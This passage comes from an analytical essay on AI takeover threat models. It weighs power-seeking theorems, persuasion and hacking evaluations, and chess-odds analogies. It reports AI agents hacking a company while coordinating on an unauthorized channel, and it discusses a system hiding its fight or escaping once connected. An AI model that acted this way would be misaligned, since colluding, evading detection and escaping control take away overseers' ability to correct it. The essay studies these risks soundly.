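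Their example is a world with five final states. Three are easy to find, but only one action out of an astronomical number leads to each of the other two. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. One that has found the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that has found all five scores 5/6. Greater intelligence could take an agent from 1/2 to 5/6 but no further, because the world has only five final states to offer. (An analyst who left one out would set this limit too low.)

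Finding the last two states might take a superintelligence, but it adds only 1/12 to the score. If D counted only goals that require one of those two states, finding them would raise the agent's score from 0 to 1. Someone who expects an AI takeover can fairly say that world domination is this kind of goal, and that an average over many goals would hide the ability that matters. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows whether our world contains such a state within the system's reach. Calculating an average over all goals would not settle either point.

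### How much power the theorems establish

Turner and colleagues use these results to argue that an agent with the best possible plan would tend to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this argument falls well short of showing that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that most people want money, but far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world.

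Thorstad also argues that POWER is the wrong kind of power for that conclusion. An agent gains POWER by getting into a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and these might include benefiting humanity or saving the whales. He adds that POWER doesn't match any of the three senses of power that Bales distinguishes when discussing disempowerment.

He seems right about this. The theorems rank states without measuring how far apart they are. An agent that avoids being shut down might increase its POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, but the ranking would be the same if the increase were one millionth. In the simple examples, the agent also gets this increase with nobody else in its world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

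### Two systems and three issues

As with the two advisers, which of two AI systems ranks higher can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose systems X and Y each try to break into a bank's computers, persuade a minister to resign, and get a factory built without anyone asking what it is for.

| Issue | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Minister | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Factory | 0.2 | 0.5 |
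| Average with equal weights | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Average with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

If the minister and the factory always have equal weights, X takes the lead when the bank's weight passes 0.375.

The result of weighting issues equally depends on how we divide them up. Suppose we replace "bank" with three issues, a bank, a power company and a telephone network, and each system has the same chance with all three as it had with the bank. With equal weights on what are now five issues, X averages 0.62 and Y averages 0.44, the same as when the bank had a weight of 0.6, although neither system has changed. A score for general ability averaged over a list of tests has the same weakness, because a list with many tests of programming and one of persuasion will favour a system that is good at programming.

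Takeover also raises a problem that no choice of weights can solve, because a plan may need several successes at once. If the chances are independent and the plan needs all three, X succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 and Y with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. Y is nearly three times as likely to succeed. If any one of the three would be enough, X leads by about 0.94 to 0.85. So even someone who knows all six numbers can't say which system is more likely to take over until they know what the plan requires. (A system that can choose its own plan would naturally prefer one that suits its strengths, if there is one.)

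### Better at everything

Some comparisons don't need weights. A third system with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 would beat both X and Y under any positive weights, because it is never worse than either. It would also beat them whether the plan needed all three successes or only one. Similarly, if an agent can do everything from one state that it could do from another, it has at least as much POWER in the first state, whatever the distribution.

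The definition of superintelligence doesn't give it an advantage over every human on every issue, though a believer in takeover may say it does. The definition covers only "nearly all" cognitive tasks, and an exception could matter if a plan depended on it. Even a system that was better than every human at every cognitive task could be worse placed than some humans on many issues, because many people have advantages that don't depend on cognitive ability. A president with the right to pardon a prisoner can free him with a signature, however dim the president is, while a superintelligence would have to persuade the president or get the prisoner out some other way. Similarly, a citizen can vote, and an officer may have the only key to a storeroom.

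A superintelligence's lead on cognitive tasks doesn't imply that it could get the president to sign, so it doesn't establish the believer's reply that the system would have his power as well as its own. It may be able to get some presidents to sign, but that is a claim about a particular system and a particular president.

Carlsmith's distinction between individual workers and organisations also matters here, because a system that could outwit any single investigator might still be found by five hundred of them searching in different places. However, the system might also have five hundred copies, and if there is a hiding place that no human would think of, adding investigators would not help.

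## Evidence from persuasion, hacking, laboratory work and software

No superintelligence exists, so nobody can test whether one could get a president to sign a pardon. Researchers can test what current AI systems do to particular people and computer networks, and they published a good deal of this work in 2026. The results are still useful, partly because researchers cannot run a trial of "power" in general and must decide beforehand who will act on whom, what will count as success, and what to compare the result with.

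Four studies cover fields that often appear in takeover stories. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set chatbots against champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has AI systems attack simulated company networks, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results of an April test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them chatbots. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 software developers to see what changed when people started using AI coding tools.

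| Field | Who acts | On whom or what | Outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Chatbots told to persuade | Paid online participants | Agreement with a UK policy, from 0 to 100 | A chat about something neutral | Up about 13 points, against 5 to 10 for human persuaders |
| Hacking | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | A simulated company network with no defenders | Full control of the network | Other models, none of which had managed it | 3 of 10 attempts |
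| Laboratory work | Beginners with chatbots and the internet | Cells and other laboratory materials | Finishing the three main tasks | Beginners with the internet only | 5.2 per cent, against 6.6 |
| Software | Developers with AI coding tools | Their own projects, and the public | Code contributed; software released; total use of apps | Similar developers without the tools; for app use, the market over time | Up 180 per cent; up about 30 per cent; no rise |

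### How a trial measures power

A controlled trial with a yes-or-no outcome estimates Dahl's M, the difference that A's action makes to the chance of B's response. Researchers randomly assign people to encounter A's action or not, then subtract the second group's response rate from the first's. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 beginners with chatbots finished the main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, so the estimated effect of the chatbots on a beginner's chance of finishing is 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014. Taken at face value, this is a small case of what Dahl called negative power, but only nine people finished, so the true effect could easily be positive.

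Random assignment also solves two problems that Dahl had. In the example of Jones and the book, he had to assume that nothing else relevant had changed. In a trial, other things do change, but they change for both groups. An AI also can't succeed as a chameleon, looking influential by picking people who were about to agree anyway, because the researchers choose whom it talks to.

The result still depends on what the chatbots were compared with. Everyone in the laboratory trial could use search engines and YouTube, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. The chatbots could have taught people a lot and still have a low M, if people could have learned most of it from videos.

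The persuasion studies have two comparisons, which are easy to mix up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. This number is the difference between two effects: the AI systems moved people about 12.9 points further than a neutral chat did, and the debaters moved them 8.3 points further. Someone who wants to know who is the better persuader needs the 4.6. Someone who wants to know whether an AI could get its way needs the 12.9, since, as with the two advisers, the highest-ranked persuader might still lose most of the time. (Neither number is strictly an M, because an average shift on a scale isn't a probability. The researchers do also report a yes-or-no outcome. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various kinds of human persuader.)

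### Persuading strangers

In the first study, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, messaged a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

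After the debaters lost, the researchers gave 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This improved their persuasive effect by about one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the estimate for AI.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then did only as well as the coached debaters. Before that, it had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims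 did.

So the AI's advantage over the experts seems to depend on the target being willing to read a lot. It might be no better than a good debater at persuading a prime minister who takes advice one page at a time. However, the slowed AI still did as well as coached champions, and an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while the number of champions is limited.

The last study involved real money. Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, competed to raise funds for Save the Children against 18 canvassers from a firm that had fundraised professionally for the charity for seven years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

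A claim that these studies support would look something like this:

*In a text conversation of about a quarter of an hour, a leading chatbot told to argue for a policy can raise a paid participant's agreement by about 13 points out of 100 more than a neutral chat would, when measured straight afterwards.*

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the policy studies answered, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

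To get from this claim to a takeover by persuasion, someone would need further conversion assumptions:

- The people who matter will talk to the system at length. The participants had signed up and were paid to.
- They will do something costly or forbidden, where a participant only had to change a rating or give up part of a pound.
- They won't check with a colleague first, or hear the other side from someone equally persuasive.
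- The effect lasts for as long as the plan needs it to.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people can restrict who reaches them online, and that their participants were talking to strangers, so the result may not hold against advisers whom the target already trusts. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and earlier research they cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. The first assumption, about access, is therefore quite safe for the general public but much less so for a military commander who controls missiles.

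The fading may matter less when persuasion only has to produce a single act. The donors were apparently no more generous than anyone else a few months later, but Save the Children already had their money. A technician who agrees to connect a system to the internet may regret it the next morning, after the system has escaped. Fading would be a much bigger problem for a system trying to govern by persuasion, because it would need people to keep complying for years.

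### Breaking into networks

Capturing AISI's simulated network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network would not have been captured if the model had done nothing, so the model's M for this outcome is its success rate, 0.3.

This claim has no domain in Baldwin's sense, though, because the network had no people in it. AISI notes that the network lacked active defenders, defensive tools, and any penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network at the start. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

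AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model did better, capturing the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good versions could easily score 3 and 6 on the first network. The second network is better evidence of improvement because no model had captured it before.

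AI models have since taken control of research systems on a well-protected network, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted in April. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, which AISI built, as that of a fictional research company, with strict access controls, protected internal traffic, software guarding individual machines, and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the research systems in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 and 12 such runs respectively. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

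The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its chance of success per run could still be below 1. A model with a chance of 0.78 would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Even 0.78 would be very high for a network that AISI had designed to resist attack.

This test also had gaps. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the network's protections for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. Nobody was on duty to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

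Other remarks from the same officials point the other way. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Haigh thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security his agency commonly finds there.

AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra and one by Irregular, an outside evaluator, may seem to conflict, but they can both be right because they are about different targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI had described its own network as hardened, so the question of whether GPT-6 Astra can break into "hardened systems" is too vague to answer.

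Irregular also found that the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was uneven. Scores rose from 94 to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent on evasion. Evasion matters most when somebody is looking for the intruder, so it is the most important of these skills for a claim about takeover, and the one least tested on a network without a security team.

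A takeover by hacking would require even more than evasion. The system would have to reach networks that nobody had connected it to, and keep control of them while their owners tried to get them back. To make a government do something, it would also have to use that control to get ministers to comply, which would again depend on what they fear and whom they believe.

### A real target

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines how the agents carried out the attack.

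This case shows that such abilities can appear outside simulations. The strongest version of the takeover claim assumes that copies of a system will keep cooperating with one another. The case lends that assumption some support, because these agents cooperated for days on a project their developer hadn't approved. It is also evidence against the claim that AI systems could never work together against people's wishes.

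The incident shows that these agents' chance of breaking into Hugging Face wasn't close to zero, unless they were very lucky. We can't estimate a success rate from it, as we could from a trial, because nobody tested the agents on a random sample of companies and counted the failures. As with Baldwin's upsets, we are more likely to hear about a striking success than about failed attempts. Hugging Face is also only one company, and a military command would have different defences and would react differently to an intruder.

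The agents didn't keep what they had done secret, either. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it. A system that wanted lasting control would have to avoid being discovered like this, or be strong enough that discovery didn't matter. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last we get. That could be right if later systems get better at hiding. The flat evasion scores on Irregular's tests give some reason to hope for more warnings, but they cover only two models.

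The Jakarta Post also reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" implies that people were involved, so these cases are better evidence of what people can do with AI than of what an AI could do against everyone.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Some takeover stories involve a disease that somebody or something would have to make. Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory tasks that work on viruses requires. One group used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their usual safety filters off, and the other worked without chatbots. Neither group had a teacher. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, and no one was trying to stop them.

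These models had done very well on written biology tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether this would carry over to practical work. It mostly didn't. The chatbot group and the others did not differ significantly in how many people finished the three main tasks, or in success on any single task. The closest to a significant difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the chatbot group and 55 per cent of the others succeeded. The test went against a conversion assumption that could have seemed obvious in early 2025, namely that a model which beats experts on biology questions would make beginners much better at biology.

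The chatbots in the trial may still have helped. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The chatbots could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

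How far this result applies to a superintelligence depends on why the beginners failed. They failed partly because the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, which better models would presumably do less often. The models were also from mid-2025, and models can improve quickly. In hacking, one model captured an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and eight months later two models captured a much better protected one every time. A result from August 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots of December 2026, and even weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might hire professionals instead of advising beginners.

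Any adviser would still face other obstacles. Cells take days to grow however good the instructions are, and beginners need practice handling them. Hiring professionals would avoid the need for practice, but a professional is much more likely than a beginner to recognise what the work is for.

### More code, but not many more users

Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap in software, where AI tools are much more advanced and the work requires no physical handling. They studied three generations of tools: those that complete a line of code, those that work with a developer in conversation, and those that work on their own. Developers made 40 per cent more contributions of code with the first generation, 140 per cent more with the second and 180 per cent more with the third. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps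 increased moderately, but the researchers found no increase in total app use.

Demirer and colleagues compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who hadn't, rather than assigning the tool at random, so some of the increase might come from people adopting AI just as they were about to get busy. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), based on 160,000 developers, reports a much smaller effect even for code. AI was writing an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but this had raised quarterly contributions by just 3.6 per cent. The results probably differ partly because Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of newer tools on the people who adopted them.

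Their explanation for the drop between code and releases is that people remain a bottleneck. Somebody has to decide what to build, check it and put it out. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that having more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For illustration, suppose the two count equally. A standard formula with this elasticity is then:

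Output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort and human effort are both 1, output is 1. Doubling AI effort alone raises output to about 1.21, and multiplying it by a million still leaves output below 1.26.

A defender of takeover claims can reply that the ceiling exists only because the formula assumes AI can't replace human effort. A superintelligence could also decide what to build and check the result, which would remove the human bottleneck in making software. This seems right, and it means the low elasticity describes a period when AI does only part of the job. But a system that still needed people for one step of its plan would face the ceiling at that step, however good it was at the others.

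Total use did not rise, and this is harder to overcome with skill because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. But a system promoting an app would only need people to choose it over someone else's, which could happen without a rise in total use. The marketplace totals don't show whether AI helps a particular developer do that.

### Several fields at once

Looking at one field at a time may understate the danger, because the same models are good at several. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy studies. It also came second to Mythos Preview in AISI's April hacking test, completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Very few people could both out-argue world champions and get halfway through a 20-hour hacking job.

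Whether skills in different domains depend on the same general ability affects how we should combine the chances of success. Suppose a plan has three steps, in persuasion, hacking and engineering, and we think a future system has a 0.5 chance of being good enough at each. If the three are independent, its chance of being good enough at all of them is 0.5³, or 0.125. If they all depend on the same general ability, a system that is good enough at one will be good enough at the others, and the chance is 0.5. A sceptic who multiplies many small probabilities as if they were independent may therefore get a number that is far too low.

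The true figure is probably between 0.125 and 0.5. Opus 4.6 is evidence that success in one field goes with success in another. Irregular's tests are evidence that it doesn't always, since GPT-6 Astra improved at attacking networks but hardly at all at evasion, although both are parts of hacking. Mid-2025 chatbots were likewise much better at answering biology questions than at helping beginners do biology. None of these studies had an AI use both persuasion and hacking on the same target, so they don't show how much one would help with the other.

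The other main argument for taking these results seriously is the pace of improvement. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, then exceeded both trends. AISI warns that its trend line isn't a prediction, and that it had only six tasks of eight hours or longer.

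These tasks vary in length but not in how strongly anyone opposes the system. A system that could do a month's work on an undefended network might still fail within an hour on one with an alert security team. The trend therefore makes it reasonable to expect rapid improvement at long tasks, but it doesn't show how quickly AI is improving relative to defenders, who can also use AI.

### What carries over to a superintelligence

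The successes of current AI systems are better evidence about what a superintelligence could do than their failures are. If a current chatbot can out-argue champion debaters in a text conversation with a willing stranger, a superintelligence could presumably do the same under the same conditions. It might well be able to persuade an unwilling minister too, but that would need separate evidence.

A weaker system's failure is usually poor evidence of what a stronger one can't do. GPT-5.6 Sol never captured AISI's hardened network, but the next model did. A failure is evidence of a limit on superintelligence only if it comes from an obstacle that more skill wouldn't remove, such as the time cells take to grow or the number of hours in a user's day.

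It often isn't clear which kind of failure we are looking at. Persuasion might fade because of how human memory works, which would limit any persuader. However, the AI's effect shrank to 14 per cent of its original size and the human persuaders' to 5 per cent, so a better persuader might have a more lasting effect. The researchers suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

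The missing security team is also hard to classify. If its absence explains the models' success, adding one would make them fail. It might stop a much better hacker too, since disconnecting a machine stops every intruder who depends on that connection. If the models succeeded because they find flaws faster than people can fix them, a security team might make little difference even against current models. AISI plans to begin some of its next tests outside the network, and said in April that it intended to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

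## Can the winner be predicted without naming the route?

Tests with an active security team will show whether particular models can beat particular defenders. Many people who expect a superintelligence to take over don't think they need to wait for the results. They think a far more intelligent opponent would win, and that they can be confident of this without knowing how it would get past the defenders. If they are right, nobody needs to list the conversion assumptions behind a takeover claim before believing it.

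### The argument from chess

Yudkowsky sets out the reasoning in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't a strong enough player to tell their styles apart. If asked what either man would play in a given position, he would guess the best move he could find himself, so he would give the same answer for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and so he predicts that Kasparov will win, which could turn out to be false.

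In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure enough of arriving that he gets into the car. To be this sure, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He doesn't have to know where the journey starts. He has spent much of his career on cases like these, in which, "not knowing the actions, we can justifiably know the consequence".

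Other people apply this to a takeover, though the essay doesn't. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports that Robert Miles compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought there was no point in discussing the details of the fight, because the weaker side can't expect to win.

The comparison makes it look unfair to demand the route. Anyone who could list a grandmaster's winning moves in advance would be a grandmaster, and anyone who could work out how a superintelligence would beat a government would have to be about as good at strategy as the superintelligence. So we should expect people to fail to describe a route whether or not one exists, and their failure is very weak evidence that there isn't one. If we refused to believe in the danger until somebody described the route, we would refuse even when takeover was certain.

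### What the prediction already specifies

We can also predict a result without the steps when no intelligence is involved. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, gives the example of a fair coin. Someone who tosses it 10,000 times can be almost certain of getting between 4,800 and 5,200 heads without being able to predict any one toss. This works because we know two general facts about coins: each side is equally likely, and the tosses don't affect one another.

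For chess, the general knowledge comes from ratings. The Elo system gives each player a number based on past results, and predicts a player's average score against an opponent like this:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. titotal is rated about 1100 and puts the chess program Stockfish 14 at 3549, so the formula gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million. The estimate is crude when the gap is this large, but nobody doubts who would win. The formula is trustworthy because it summarises a huge number of games between people who were trying to beat each other, and no such record exists for contests between governments and superintelligences.

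"Kasparov will beat Mr. G at chess" leaves out the moves but very little else. It specifies both sides and the result in dispute, and the rules of chess supply the permitted means, the time limit and the starting forces. This would satisfy Baldwin, who was asking to know the game when he remarked on holding a bridge hand at a poker table, and that can be answered without knowing the moves. Yudkowsky is careful here, because he claims to know Kasparov's motives only "within the confines of the chess board". If he had said merely that Kasparov would "win" against Mr. G, we would have to ask what they were playing, since Kasparov might well lose to him at tennis or in a lawsuit.

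Reaching the airport also depends on more than the driver. Yudkowsky describes the friend's knowledge of the city as a relation between the friend and the city. We take for granted that there is an open road to the airport, because people drive to airports every day. If the airport is on an island and the last ferry has gone, even the best planner will not get his passenger there by car.

Earlier, we divided an actor's chance of success into the chance that a workable approach exists and the chance that the actor finds it and carries it out. The chess argument gives us good reason to think a superintelligence would very likely find and carry out a workable approach if one exists, but it doesn't help us estimate the chance that one exists. In chess, we know the stronger player has ways to win from the usual starting position because stronger players regularly do.

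Still, the objection succeeds against one version of Baldwin's demand. Someone can sensibly give a superintelligence a 0.7 chance of escaping a particular government's control within ten years "by any means", without specifying the means. But the claim must still specify the target, the issue, the time and what each side starts with, because those details make the chess prediction so safe.

### Playing without a queen

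In chess the two sides start equal, whereas a new AI system starts with no territory or army, on computers that belong to somebody else. Chess players can study unequal starts through games played at "odds", in which the stronger player starts without some pieces to make the game fair.

titotal used odds to find out how large a head start an amateur needs against Stockfish. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by swapping pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale of piece values, an extra queen means 39 points against 30, which is 30 per cent more. Once both sides have lost their knights and bishops it means 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and the program has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row before managing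 a draw, and took another thirty or so to win one.

titotal concludes that the reasoning attributed to Miles proves too much. It would also predict that Stockfish beats an amateur without its queen, which is false. There must be some imbalance of resources that no amount of skill can overcome.

This seems right, but Stockfish makes the imbalance look smaller than it is. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so its calculations give little preference to moves that would confuse a human. Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to give odds to people. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to keep that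 tension.

Training for odds made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024, a version with an ordinary network played without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and won two games, drew two and lost six. That December, a version trained for odds gave a knight to Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, and won six games, drew seven and lost one. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the strength of the version that plays without a queen at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time allowed. titotal would presumably lose nearly every game against that version, even though the same odds were comfortable against Stockfish.

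Most of the results since then come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers. He reports them in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), which includes posts by the organiser of the Jerusalem event. Kaufman is hardly neutral, but anyone can look up the games online.

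| Leela plays without | Time for the human | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute for the whole game | Players rated above 3000 online at this speed | Leela won 338, drew 50, lost 58 |
| Queen, while the human plays without a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess | Leela lost 14–20 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
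| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong club players and masters, average rating 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | Leela won 8½–½ |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, former United States champion | Leela won 1, drew 5, lost 2 |

Skill makes up for much more missing material than experts expected. Kaufman writes that for decades it seemed obvious that an extra rook was enough for a master to beat a superhuman program in a long game. Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost 14–2 in fast games with an extra knight, as The Spectator's *Man and machine* also reports. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* says that Nakamura then tried again with an extra rook and was surprised to lose 9½–4½. Xiong was the only grandmaster or master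 in his challenge to finish ahead, and even he was behind after his first day.

The human's thinking time matters about as much as the pieces the engine gives up. When Leela gave a rook, it performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games and 2321 in long ones, although it moved quickly in both. Under the Elo formula, a gap of that size means the lower-rated player can expect to score only about 3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the opponents in the long games were much weaker and many were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their ability. But it fits the other results, in which Benjamin won a long match at the same odds at which Caruana, a far stronger player, lost badly in fast games.

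Even with plenty of time, people had to play very accurately to win. In Jerusalem, no one with an extra rook won while scoring below 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players scored over 90 per cent and lost. Kaufman estimates that a long match would be fair against a human rated about 2400 if Leela gave a rook, and about 2600 if it gave a knight. The very best players are rated above 2800. Blass (2025) wrote in October that Leela would still lose long games to them at knight odds, though its developers believe it will one day beat them without a rook.

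Leela also does worse when it misjudges its opponent's strength. It plays as though the human is good enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often lets weaker players repeat moves and claim a draw when it could have beaten them. In Jerusalem its performance rating was 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall. These are small samples, but Kaufman says the pattern is normal for the odds programs.

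At the extreme, the rules of chess make skill irrelevant. A player with only a king left can never give checkmate. Anyone who knows this can be certain, without considering any moves, that even the best player in the universe would not win from that position.

These results suggest that our head start in resources can matter but won't necessarily protect us. Nobody could have worked out Leela's score at rook odds from its intelligence alone, because the score also depended on who was playing and how long they had to think. We also can't tell from these results whether humanity's lead over a new superintelligence is more like an extra knight or three extra queens. titotal points out that human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered, so 30 per cent more people would not be equivalent to an extra queen. But an AI system that people caught early might face every army in the world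 while still relying on people for electricity.

### Changing the game

A superintelligence wouldn't have to accept the handicap. A commenter in the forum discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* says he could flip the board over if he started losing to a grandmaster, but that this would probably count as a forfeit unless he could also overpower his opponent or coerce the judges. A contest between an AI and a government has no judges to declare a forfeit. titotal agrees that the real world offers secrets, betrayals, new technology and far more strategies than chess, and that all of these favour the more intelligent side. One reader replies that a superintelligence would hide the fight from people until it had made sure of winning.

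This makes a superintelligence more dangerous than Leela, but it also weakens the argument from chess. We were confident about Kasparov because he was playing a fixed game with a long record of results. If the players can change the rules, that record no longer applies, and we lose most of our reason for being confident about who will win.

An actor may or may not be able to change the game. A prisoner who is the best chess player in the building can't make the guards decide his release by a game of chess. An AI system on a sealed computer can't move a contest to the financial markets unless someone connects it to them or a flaw lets it connect itself. The claim that a system could choose the game is therefore another claim about power, in this case power over whoever decides what the system has access to.

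That target may be easy to influence. Companies already let AI systems read email, spend money and write software because it is useful, so people may move the contest to the area where the system is strongest without being prompted. This seems to me a better argument for the defender than the comparison with Kasparov, because it is about a real group of people and includes a reason they would go along.

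People can change the game too. A chess engine that is losing doesn't risk being deleted by its opponent, but an AI system does. Waiting doesn't always help the system either, since its developer may replace it with a newer model or a rival laboratory may build something better. It gains from waiting only if its position improves faster than theirs, which depends on how quickly people are giving it access and how well they can watch it.

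### What nobody can predict

More intelligence can't improve a result that is already as good as possible. Any careful adult can draw every game of noughts and crosses against a superintelligence, because people can learn to play perfectly and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In other tasks, even the best possible result is poor. If someone chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a fair die and hides the result, no opponent can win more than a third of the rounds on average, however well it understands the person rolling the die.

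Chaos sets a similar limit on forecasting. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two starting points that are almost identical soon lead to completely different results. The weather is the standard example, and detailed forecasts of it become useless after about ten days. If errors double in a fixed time, then:

Forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

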